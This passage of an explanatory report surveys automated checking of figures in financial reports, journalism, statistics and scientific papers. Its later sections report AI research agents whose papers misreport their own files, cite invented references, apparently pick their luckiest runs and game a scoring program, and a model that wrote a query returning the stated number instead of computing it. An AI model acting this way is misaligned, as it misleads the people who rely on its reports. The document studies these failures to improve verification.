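The current version can check only three relationships: the balance sheet equation (assets equal liabilities plus equity), gross margin, and the current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). It has only three filings, the fiscal 2023 reports of Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, so a question about Apple's gross margin in fiscal 2025 would return Skipped. The release notes for Agentic FinSearch describe an online index of filings, still in development, that would extend the tool to all companies registered with the US regulator.

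Even with only three formulas, the program needed exceptions. Tesla's balance sheet has an item called temporary equity, which belongs to neither liabilities nor ordinary equity. Leaving it out makes the two sides differ by 0.2%, so the program would flag a correct balance sheet. Banks and insurers often don't separate current assets from other assets, so they have no current ratio, and the program marks such claims Not Applicable. Every new formula will need similar research before it works across thousands of companies.

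The tool checks only the claims that the assistant registers when it answers. No second model has to read the text, so the check is fast and repeatable. But a margin that the assistant fails to register goes unchecked, like an untagged figure in Proof-Carrying Numbers.

The tolerance could also cause errors, depending on how the program stores a margin. It is the larger of 0.005 and 0.01% of the filed value. Apple's gross margin in fiscal 2025 was 46.9052%. If the program stored it as the fraction 0.469052, an incorrect claim of "46.5%" would pass. If it stored 46.9052, the correctly rounded "46.9%" would fail.

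The developers aim for at least 80% coverage on a set of 24 questions, but they count a claim as covered if it receives any verdict. Taken literally, that includes a verdict of Skipped, so the tool could reach the target without settling 80% of the claims.

### Is anyone in finance using such checkers?

No bank, data provider, auditor or regulator appears to have published results from recomputing the figures in reports written by language models. Agentic FinSearch describes its checker as running in production, but this means only that users can install it and run it by clicking a button. Columbia Engineering's *Demo* presents the same tool as a demonstration and a reference architecture for the industry, and names no institution that uses it. The published results for VeriFin also come only from research tests. Banks may have private checkers, but outsiders cannot judge how well they work.

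Fixed rules already routinely check the filings themselves. The XBRL US rule on ratios, for example, tests the figures that companies submit to the regulator. Those figures are tagged, so the checker doesn't have to interpret sentences. The existence of such rules doesn't show that anyone applies them to AI-written prose.

Products that draft financial text seem to depend on human review. Anthropic publishes a collection of example agents for financial firms, including one that reads earnings calls and filings, updates a financial model and drafts a note. Luo and colleagues examined the collection and found general quality checks for spreadsheets and presentations, but no systematic way to test each claim in a note against its source. The agents are instructed to leave every draft for a person to approve.

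A survey suggests that human review lets errors through, though its source has an interest in that conclusion. Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams, surveyed its own users and published the results in September 2026. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports the main findings:

- 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year.
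- 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client.
- 23% of firms had comprehensive safeguards, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review.
- 25% of respondents wanted automated verification inside the tools they already use.

The article's title claims more than these results support. The 62% is a share of respondents rather than firms, and some had in mind errors that reached only a colleague. Many were guessing, as Randall writes that "of the 62 percent", 46 percent chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". If that means 46% of all respondents, only 16% of respondents had a firmer reason to believe an error had escaped. If it means 46% of the 62%, that share rises to 33%. Macabacus has 75,000 users, but the article does not give the number who responded. The survey also covers AI errors of every kind, so it can't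 show how many involved wrong figures.

### The failures at consulting firms

The best-known recent failures were in reports by large consulting firms, and they mainly involved invented sources. Most of these were not financial reports, but clients and governments use such reports to make spending decisions.

Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes two cases. A Canadian province paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan for its health workforce. A local news outlet, the *Independent*, found that the plan cited papers that did not exist, some under the names of real researchers. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and that the corrections did not affect its findings. In Australia, Deloitte gave the government a partial refund for a 237-page report on the welfare system that cited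 nonexistent papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026. Organizations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analyzed the report, which had 45 citations. Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, describes the report as full of fabrications and mangled citations.

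In July 2026, GPTZero found fake footnotes, misattributed claims and made-up sources in four PwC reports on the Middle East. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). The link in one footnote contained a ChatGPT tracking tag.

Recalculating figures would not have caught most of these errors. A false statement that a hospital uses AI contains nothing to calculate, and neither does a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. One PwC error did involve a number, the claim that 70% of chief executives in the Middle East expected generative AI to reshape their business. The report cited a PwC survey for this, but the footnote led to a news article that never mentioned the survey. A checker limited to that article would have found no figure to compare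 with the 70%, so it would have abstained. That would have helped only if PwC's publishing rules required someone to investigate every unverified number.

An invented source can also affect a report's numbers. In the Canadian report, according to the *Independent*, Deloitte drew on made-up papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If an analyst types a figure from such a paper into a spreadsheet, a program can recompute every later step correctly and still confirm a result that rests on a figure with no real source. Preventing this takes a separate check that each cited paper exists and contains the figure. A program can look up a title in a library database by a fixed rule, but finding the right figure in the paper raises the same problems of period, unit and measure as finding it in a filing.

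## What has checking found in journalism and official statistics?

When researchers compared 392 numerical claims in published articles with the data behind them, about one in eight was wrong. People wrote those articles before language models were in common use. There are few measurements of how often figures in AI-written news are wrong, and the newsrooms that describe their methods rely on people to check.

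### How AggChecker ranked possible queries

The 392 claims come from a test of a program called AggChecker. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) compares the program to a spell checker. AggChecker takes an article and its dataset, translates each numerical claim into a database query and runs the query. If the result doesn't round to the stated number, it marks the claim as probably wrong.

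One article, from the news site FiveThirtyEight, counted lifetime bans in American football and said that one was for gambling. The dataset never uses the phrase "lifetime ban". It has a column for the number of games a player missed, which contains "indef" for an indefinite suspension. The right query is therefore:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM nflsuspensions WHERE games = 'indef' AND category = 'gambling'`

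AggChecker ranked the possible queries by three kinds of evidence:

- **Keywords:** it compared the names and values in the dataset with the words around the number and in the headings above it.
- **Theme:** claims in one article tend to use the same columns. AggChecker guessed a query for every claim, counted which columns and calculations came up most, and favored those in the next round of guesses, until the guesses settled.
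- **Result:** it ran thousands of likely queries and favored those that returned the stated number.

With *T*(*q*) and *K*(*q*) for how well a query *q* fits the theme and the keywords, its probability was proportional to

*T*(*q*) × *K*(*q*) × *R*(*q*),

where *R*(*q*) is 0.999 if the result rounds to the stated number and 0.001 if it doesn't. In the gambling example, theme and keywords together favored counting every gambling suspension, by about 3.6 to 1. But that count is five, while the count of indefinite suspensions for gambling is one, as the article stated, so AggChecker preferred the right query.

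This use of the stated number carries the risk described earlier, that a checker will find some calculation to fit a wrong figure. The test shows how large the risk was. The counts below follow from the published percentages, which imply 48 wrong claims and 344 correct ones:

| Evidence used | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 45 | about 293 |
| Keywords and results | 34 | 70 |
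| Keywords, results and theme | 34 | 60 |

AggChecker missed 11 more wrong claims when it used the stated number. Without that number, however, it flagged most of the correct claims, which would have made it useless to an editor. Even with the full version, only 36% of the flagged claims were actually wrong. Jo and colleagues also chose the value 0.999 because it worked well on these same articles, so the results may slightly overstate how well AggChecker performs.

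### The errors, and the person who confirmed them

The test covered 53 articles and summaries from sources such as the *New York Times*, FiveThirtyEight, Wikipedia and the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Seventeen of them contained at least one wrong claim. Jo and colleagues wrote the correct queries by hand and asked the articles' authors about unclear cases. Three of the authors' replies show how different the causes can be:

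| Published claim | Value in the data | Author's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three lifetime bans were for repeated substance abuse | 4 | The data changed after publication |
| Two politicians gave money to 64 candidates | 63 | The author agreed that it should be 63 |
| 13% of developers are only self-taught | 14% | A rounding error or typo |

AggChecker raised false alarms, so it left the final decision to a person. It colored doubtful claims, and a user could point at one to read its query in plain language. If the query was wrong, the user could pick another from a list or build one from suggested parts. In a study with eight people, seven of them computer science majors, users found the right query among the top five suggestions for 83% of the claims. They worked about six times faster than when they wrote queries themselves. They also caught every wrong claim, compared with 30% without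 the tool, but the six articles contained only three wrong claims.

### What followed AggChecker

Language models have greatly improved the translation step. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer, 2025) tested a successor on the same 392 claims. It caught 43 of the 48 wrong claims and mistakenly flagged 29 correct ones. The test cost $18.12, or less than five cents a claim. The models were GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, so current ones would probably do better.

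CEDAR hides the stated number from the model that writes the query. When the model could see the number, it sometimes wrote a query that returned that number without computing it from the data. For the claim that Malaysia Airlines had two fatal accidents, for example, it wrote a query that just returned 2. CEDAR uses the stated number only after the query is written, to reject queries whose results are of a different order of magnitude.

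CEDAR starts with cheap methods and moves to expensive ones when the cheap ones fail. If method *i* succeeds with probability *A*ᵢ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − ∏(1 − *A*ᵢ), so two methods that each work 90% of the time should together succeed 99% of the time. This assumes that the methods fail independently, which Jayasekara and Trummer acknowledge is a simplification. With the target set at 99%, CEDAR's verdicts were right for 358 of the 392 claims, or 91%.

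CEDAR also marks a claim as correct if none of its methods produces a query that runs. An editor would take that as confirmation, even though CEDAR was unable to check the claim.

Other researchers have checked claims against larger collections of data. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system that searches several databases and shows the exact query behind each verdict. It reached 94.3% accuracy on TabFact, a standard set of statements about Wikipedia tables. But *ClaimDB* (2026) points out that such tests use evidence small enough to fit in a model's input, whereas a politician's claim about crime may rest on a file of every recorded incident. A high score on TabFact is therefore weak evidence that a system can check claims of that kind.

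### Why news is harder to check than company filings

News stories usually lack the tagged figures found in company filings and the formulas that filings often declare, and they may not name their source. Jo and colleagues accepted only articles that clearly identified their dataset, so their results describe the articles that are easiest to check. Even in these, 30% of the claims did not state the kind of calculation, such as a count or a sum, and an average dataset allowed about 38 billion possible queries.

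Public data also change. The article on football bans appeared on August 28, and its dataset was updated on September 22. A checker would have correctly verified the article's claim of three bans for substance abuse against the August version and correctly rejected it against the September version. The site added a note about the update below the article but left the claim unchanged.

Definitions cause more trouble in politics than in accounting, where a standard or the company itself usually settles them. One claim in a fact-checking dataset is that unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, but over 10% if it includes people who have stopped looking for work. Another is that US discretionary spending rose by more than 20% in two years, or by more than 80% with the economic stimulus included. A program could compute all four figures, given the data, but the dispute is over which to use.

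A claim may also be false even though its number is accurate. A social media post claimed that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had quietly deleted 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (Venktesh, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the post exaggerated a clerical correction. Subtracting the new total from the old one would not have shown that the change was a correction.

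### Model judgement in the CheckThat! competition

CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software. In 2025, one of its tasks used real claims that contained numbers or dates and had already been judged by professional fact-checkers. For each claim, the teams received up to 100 passages of text from the web and had to choose a verdict of True, False or Conflicting, which meant that the evidence supported the claim only in part. The Arabic claims had only the verdicts True and False.

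The organizers scored entries by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the separate verdicts, here out of 100. The last column shows what a program would score by calling every claim False:

| Language | Test claims | Best entry | Always "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,656 | 59.54 | 25.57 |
| Spanish | 1,806 | 50.34 | 30.67 |
| Arabic | 482 | 96.15 | 36.41 |

The team LIS won in all three languages. In English, it was the only one of ten teams to beat an earlier baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lowest English entry scored 25.57, the same as always answering False. Venktesh and colleagues attribute the high Arabic score partly to the Arabic task having two verdicts instead of three, and partly to better retrieval. The other three Arabic entries scored between 36 and 64, so having only two verdicts did not make the task easy.

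The systems that the organizers describe retrieved passages, and a language model or a trained classifier then chose the label. None of them ran a calculation to reach its verdict. *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025* (Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy, 2025) instructed its model to answer True if the evidence confirmed at least 75% of the claim's numerical and causal content, so a claim with four figures could be labelled True with one of them wrong.

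These judgements can also be less reliable on new claims. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, trained a model that scored 0.945 out of 1 on claims set aside for validation, but only 0.42 on the official test. They suspect that the model had learned patterns specific to their data.

The low scores do not show that recomputation would fail on news. The evidence was text, often with no table to calculate from. In English, 27% of the training claims concerned dates or events, such as whether a 1974 film inspired a song title. The labels also came from fact-checkers' verdicts on whole claims, which depend on context as well as the figure. The 2026 task still relies on model judgement. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), teams receive 20 pieces of step-by-step reasoning from a language model for each claim and rank them to find the best verdict.

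### What newsrooms use

Newsrooms use AI daily, but the published accounts describe human checks on it. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that AI contributes to more than 200 stories a day there and that a person checks every one. If each story had five figures, checking 1,000 figures a day at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours. Trattner, a media researcher at the University of Bergen, argues that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. That makes sense for figures, since a reporter who built a spreadsheet will spot a wrong total faster than an editor who sees only the finished draft. This advantage shrinks as the reporter does less of the analysis.

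*New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes News Agent, an internal tool at the newspaper that combines archive search, stylebook checks and document analysis. More than 100 journalists put about 4,500 questions to one of its predecessors, a search tool for the Epstein files, in roughly four months. News Agent's functions help reporters find sources rather than recalculate figures.

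Human review does not catch everything. When the *Daily Beast* tried using AI to write 150-word news summaries, an error got through despite safeguards (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*). An error rate can't be estimated from one case, and no news organization seems to have published one for the figures in its AI-assisted stories. Editors are still learning to check such figures. *How to Edit Data Stories in the Age of AI?* (GIJN, 2026), a November training session run by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, covered how to check figures when a reporter has used AI.

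Tools that compare a story with its dataset remain at the research stage. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, built a browser extension that places an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table and a chart builder beside an article. They watched 22 people use it on one data-driven story. Some started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some worked in the opposite order, and others used both side by side. Participants checked the AI mainly with charts, and trusted it less when its answers were inconsistent. The reader has to supply the dataset, so the tool depends on journalists publishing their data.

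### Energy statistics and the World Bank

The best evidence from an official body comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that publishes a yearly report on world energy of more than 600 pages. Staff checked 1,539 statistical claims in the 2018 edition by hand, with three experts checking each one, and the process took months.

In *Scrutinizer*, Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues (2020) trained a program on the records of those checks to suggest queries. For the claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, it predicts the table, the row, the years and the formula. An expert confirms or corrects the suggestions, and the program learns from the answers. In a trial with the agency's fact-checkers, the program halved the average checking time to less than a minute per claim. At that rate, one person could check all 1,539 claims in about 26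 hours.

An expert still had to judge some of the wording. The report said that oil use on roads "scarcely grows" in the 15 years after 2025. The program computed an average increase of 0.012 million barrels a day per year, but the expert had to decide whether "scarcely" was fair. The program's formula divided the total increase by 16 instead of 15, which makes no practical difference here but could matter for a claim given to more decimal places.

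Karagiannis and colleagues also point out that when the program finds no query that gives the stated number, the claim may be wrong or the program may have ruled out the right query too early, so a person has to find out which.

The trial shows that the method can save experts time, but not that the IEA adopted it. Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol from the World Bank's data group that marks verified figures, is at an earlier stage. Solatorio demonstrates it in a chat application, but neither the World Bank nor any national statistical office appears to have published results from using such a check in a public service.

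Statistical offices could remove several obstacles that journalists face, because they control the data, the definitions and the record of revisions. But Solatorio warns that a verification mark ties a number to the institution that supplied it, so data providers may hesitate to take part if they fear liability. Adoption would then depend on rules that divide responsibility among the provider, the application's developers and the company behind the model.

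## What has checking found in scientific papers?

Programs that recompute statistics have found inconsistent numbers in about half of the psychology articles they could test, all written before language models were in common use. In one study of papers by AI agents, 5% to 77% of the papers disagreed with the agent's own files, depending on the agent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the psychology check tested only whether an article's numbers agreed with one another. Numbers can pass that test and still not match the code and logs that should have produced them.

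### GRIM and statcheck

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check that needs only a reported mean and the number of answers behind it. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. Suppose 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 in whole numbers. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44, and 87 gives 3.48. A mean of 3.47 would need a total of 86.75, so no set of 25 answers can produce it.

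With *n* answers, a mean *m* reported to two decimals is possible only if some whole number *k* satisfies

|*k*/*n* − *m*| ≤ 0.005.

When a mean is calculated from 25 answers, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values pass GRIM, so the test would catch about three quarters of randomly mistyped decimals. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal value passes, so the test can't detect these errors. Averaging several questions has the same effect as adding people, because 25 people who each answer four questions give 100 answers.

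In the published version of *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers could test only 71 of 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Of those 71, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

An impossible mean shows that the paper contains an error but doesn't identify it. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, a mean of 3.47 would be possible, since 66/19 rounds to 3.47, and the mistake would be in the stated number of answers. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes cases in which critics misapplied the test, which requires whole-number data and a known sample size.

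A program called statcheck recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Psychologists report it in a standard format such as "t(15) = 2.3, p = .034", where 2.3 is the test statistic and 15 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate it.

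This check also has to allow for rounding in the test statistic. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, which made the same comparison in a spreadsheet, gives the example of a test statistic of 2.3 reported with a p-value of .034. The exact p-value for 2.3 is .0362, but any value from 2.25 to 2.35 could have been rounded to 2.3. That range gives p-values from .033 to .040, so the reported p-value is consistent with the test statistic.

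*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* reports what statcheck found in eight major journals. About half of the articles it could read had at least one inconsistent p-value. In about 13%, an error may have changed the conclusion, for example by making a result look statistically significant when it was not. On average, only about 11% of the p-values in an article were inconsistent, so errors were much less common per number than per document, as with the investment memos.

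Statcheck easily extracts results in the standard format but misses those in any other. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*, statcheck could extract results from 174 of 220 papers. The researchers excluded one paper in which all 15 tests of one kind were inconsistent, and found at least one inconsistency in 67 of the other 173.

One result in the excluded paper was "χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002", but statcheck computed a p-value of 1. The researchers thought the degrees of freedom might be wrong. With one degree of freedom instead of 120, the p-value would be .0017, which rounds to the reported .002. The paper may therefore have reported the sample size as the degrees of freedom, in which case the p-value and the conclusion were right.

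### How Skepthical checks numbers

Skepthical, a reviewing tool that anyone can use online, extends this kind of check to ordinary text and tables. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe how it works. Separate parts of the tool check mathematics, citations, numbers and general problems. The part for numbers has four main steps:

1. **Extract.** Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each read the paper and list numerical statements to check. For each one, they copy the number, quote at least eight consecutive words around it and choose one of eleven kinds of check.
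2. **Compare.** An ordinary program keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same number, quotation and kind of check.
3. **Reread.** A third model, GPT-4.1, sees the quotation but not the extracted number, and reports which number it finds there. The statement goes forward only if all three models agree.
4. **Calculate.** A fixed Python function does the arithmetic.

The eleven functions test, for example, whether a table's rows and columns add up, whether percentages sum to 100, whether a ratio or difference is right, and whether the abstract gives the same figure as the body. One astrophysics paper reported that a new method was about 200 times faster and cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780/200 is 3.9, so the figures are consistent. When Zubeldia and colleagues changed the 4 minutes to 6, the speedup calculated from the times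 fell to 130 times.

The agreement rule prevents a misread number from causing a false alarm, but it also removes any statement that only one model found. GPT-5.5 therefore reads the whole paper again for errors that the fixed checks missed. Skepthical marks these findings as not mechanically verified.

### Planted errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical and eleven other reviewers using 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They had language models plant 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in copies of these papers. In each field, 45 of the errors were numerical, and the rest involved mathematics, citations or general problems such as contradictions. A panel of three models then judged whether each review had found each error.

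The table shows how many of the numerical errors selected systems caught. It also gives the share of all their flags on the unaltered papers that were clearly false. Those flags cover every kind of problem, so the last two columns do not measure false alarms about numbers alone. Claude Code is a coding agent, here running Claude Opus 4.7:

| System | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
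|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 80.0% | 80.0% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 88.9% | 95.6% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 79.5% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79.1% | 84.4% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence prompt | 42.2% | 42.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91.1% | 86.7% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

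Fixed checks had no clear advantage over a strong model at catching errors that a reader can find in the paper itself. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Skepthical without running any code. Claude Code, which wrote and ran its own Python scripts, did slightly better there, catching 41 errors to Skepthical's 36. In machine learning, Skepthical caught 41 and Claude Code 39.

The instructions mattered more than the choice between these systems. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no scripts, although it could have, and caught fewer than half of the numerical errors. The detailed instructions specified what to check.

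Skepthical's fixed functions also account for only part of its 80%. When Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude trace the 36 errors to the parts of the review that mentioned them, 27 were in the numerical audit and nine appeared only elsewhere. The audit's share would be 60% of the 45 errors, and some of those findings may have come from GPT-5.5's extra reading. The audit missed the rest because the models had never selected those statements for a check. The same loss during extraction limits checkers of financial reports.

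Zubeldia and colleagues argue that Skepthical's method is more valuable than the equal catch rates suggest, because a person can inspect and rerun its calculations. But a person can also inspect and rerun Claude Code's scripts, so the advantage over an agent is smaller and depends on whether the agent wrote a script.

Skepthical also had low rates of false flags in both fields. GPT-5.5 with the short checklist caught more numerical errors, but about one in five of its flags was false. Half of all false flags concerned claims about mathematics. The false-flag rates are less certain than the catch rates, because the models that judged the flags often disagreed. A person checked the judgments on planted errors for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody checked the judgments on false flags.

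Using both systems may catch more errors than using either alone. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical caught a numerical error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code did, so at their catch rates the two together would have missed about one of the 45 errors. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and Claude Code about $1.73.

### Comparing AI-written papers with a rerun

A paper can pass all these checks and still report a meaningless result. One AI system wrote a paper that reported a score of 1,538,006.69 for its new method and 1,537,927.99 for an older one. The comparison was coherent, but the task's official score runs from 0 to 1. The system had reported its own internal measure, and its code crashed when researchers ran it with the official scoring program.

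Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) found this paper in an audit at Google, which they report in *ScientistOne*. Their Chain-of-Evidence standard requires every claim to trace back through recorded steps to a source, such as a log line or a published paper. They built a research system, Science One, to meet the standard and compared it with four others. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as sending data between cloud regions at the lowest cost, for a total of 75 papers. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

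The audit has four parts:

- **Score:** a language model finds the main score in the paper, and a program compares it with five reruns of the submitted code.
- **Rules:** five runs of a language model judge whether the code breaks the task's rules, and the majority decides.
- **References:** a program looks up every reference in academic databases, with a model resolving near matches.
- **Method:** a language model judges whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code, again by majority vote.

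Only the score comparison resembles the deterministic checks in earlier sections. If the reruns have a mean of *s̄* and a standard deviation of σ, the relative tolerance is

max(1%, 3σ/|*s̄*|).

This allows for scores that vary from run to run. One paper reported 3,311 when the reruns averaged 3,214, a gap of about 3%, and narrowly failed. The researchers left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the speed of the computer, so each system had 12 scores to check:

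| System | Scores that matched | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

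A good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others. DeepScientist's scores almost always matched, but a fifth of its references did not exist. Its one wrong score was a cost, where lower is better, but the paper presented it as a benefit, so the worst result looked like the best.

Most of the scores that failed were not simply invented. AI Scientist-v2 had seven failures, and in four of them the paper gave a score from a different version of the code. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a version the system had tested only to study one component. The same misattribution was common in *Into the Unknown*. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures had technical causes, such as helper files that were missing when the researchers ran the code on its own.

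Across all five problems, the researchers found nine cases where the paper and the rerun differed by less than 5% on the same measure. Random variation could explain any one of these gaps, but the paper reported the better result in all nine. If either direction were equally likely, that would happen only once in 512 times, so the systems may have been choosing lucky runs.

### How far to trust Google's comparison

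The people who built Science One also designed the audit, and they built the system to pass similar checks. Before Science One releases a paper, it discards code it has flagged for breaking the rules, compares numbers with logs and checks citations. The audit shows that this design can work, but an outside group might have chosen tests that suited another system better.

The comparison with AI Scientist-v2 is especially uncertain because Google's team had to rewrite many of the system's instructions to get it to attempt these problems. Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to this mismatch between the system and the problems, and they advise readers to ignore its results on rules and methods. They also acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from their own systems.

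The samples are also small. Science One had 12 matches out of 12, but its true rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, so this result doesn't reliably distinguish it from DeepScientist, which had 11 out of 12. People confirmed the failures on scores, rules and references, but they did not systematically search for failures the audit had missed.

Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), states that rival systems often described sophisticated algorithms, "like 'hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers'", when their code was a simple heuristic. In the technical paper, however, that description comes from Science One's own failure on the method check. The paper it generated claimed that a language model guided the search, but the code never called one. The announcement does call Science One an experimental prototype that is not ready for production.

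Science One also tags each number with a line in the experiment log, much as Proof-Carrying Numbers tags a number with a record. A program then compares the two. Of 639 numerical claims in the 15 papers, 627 passed, and most of the 12 failures came from misreading the text, such as treating "80GB GPU" as a result. But the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so if the log records 80%, a claim of 76% or 84% passes. It can also accept a match up to three lines away from the tagged line, where a log may record a different run.

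Recomputation doesn't check wording such as "near-optimal". Meng and colleagues found that such exaggerations remained in some of the papers that an automated reviewer rejected.

### Papers that do not match their files

A larger study tested general-purpose agents that nobody had built for tracing claims. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science, with 39 papers from each agent. For every paper, two of the researchers compared the text with the code, settings and result files:

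| Agent and model | Paper does not match files | Papers with fake references | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

These percentages correspond to about two, 12 and 30 papers. The researchers list the mismatches under "fabricated results", but the category also includes settings that differ between the paper and the code, and components that the paper describes but the agent never built. Kimi Code did report results for comparison methods it never ran. But the 77% can't be read as the share of papers with invented results, and it isn't an error rate per number, because one mismatch is enough to count a paper.

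A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can easily miss these problems. An automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to a major conference. When AI reviewers could also inspect the files, Claude Code's average was 0.85 points lower. The two averages came from different reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

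Codex had a low mismatch rate, but it often presented its work as a pilot study with a small experiment and cautious claims, which leaves less to get wrong. A score based only on agreement with the files would rank such papers highly, just as accuracy scores can favor reports that contain little information.

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited claims from their own research system, XCIENTIST, and three others. In the three others, 58 of 171 claims about experimental results lacked confirmed support. Six of the 58 did not match the records, and the records for the other 52 were too incomplete to decide. A checker should abstain on claims like those 52. For XCIENTIST, the audit confirmed one mismatch among 137 claims about experimental results and could not settle seven. Here too, the developers of one of the audited systems designed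 the audit.

### When a rerun fails

A failed rerun may show only that the person or agent rerunning the code made a mistake. Google's audit was easier to rerun because each problem came with a fixed scoring program. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 conference papers. The best agent succeeded on 14 of the 34 papers with released code, data and trained models. For papers without code, the best agent succeeded on 15%.

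These rates do not mean that most of the papers were wrong. The researchers had verified that the necessary files were available for the first group, and failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. The agents often gave up early or wrote code without checking any of its output against the paper's numbers. A checker that treated every failed rerun as a false claim would raise many false alarms. None of the four agents used the strongest models available, so stronger models may fail less often.

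### What a successful rerun leaves open

A rerun can match a paper's reported result exactly without showing how that result was selected. Suppose an agent trains the same model 20 times with different random starting values, and accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best run will typically reach about 81.9%. If the paper reports that run and the code stores its starting value, a rerun will give 81.9% every time. The checker would need the logs of all 20 runs, or new runs with different starting values, to find that 80% is the fairer figure.

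Science One's three runs on a problem about scheduling database transactions produced programs that scored between 3,636 and 3,906. Meng and colleagues state that they report the best of three runs for every system. Rerunning the best program would confirm its score of 3,906 but would not show that another run scored 7% lower.

Code can also earn a real score by exploiting the scoring program. In one of the five problems, the task is to arrange a table's columns so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. DeepScientist's code rearranged the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then put the original headings back, so values ended up under the wrong headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but did not check the columns, so the score of 0.697 passed the rerun.

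The same trick appeared in a paper by AI-Researcher and in one by Science One. The audit counted only AI-Researcher's as a violation, because two of the five judgments flagged DeepScientist's code and only one flagged Science One's. Meng and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. Science One therefore has at least one violation, although the table lists zero.

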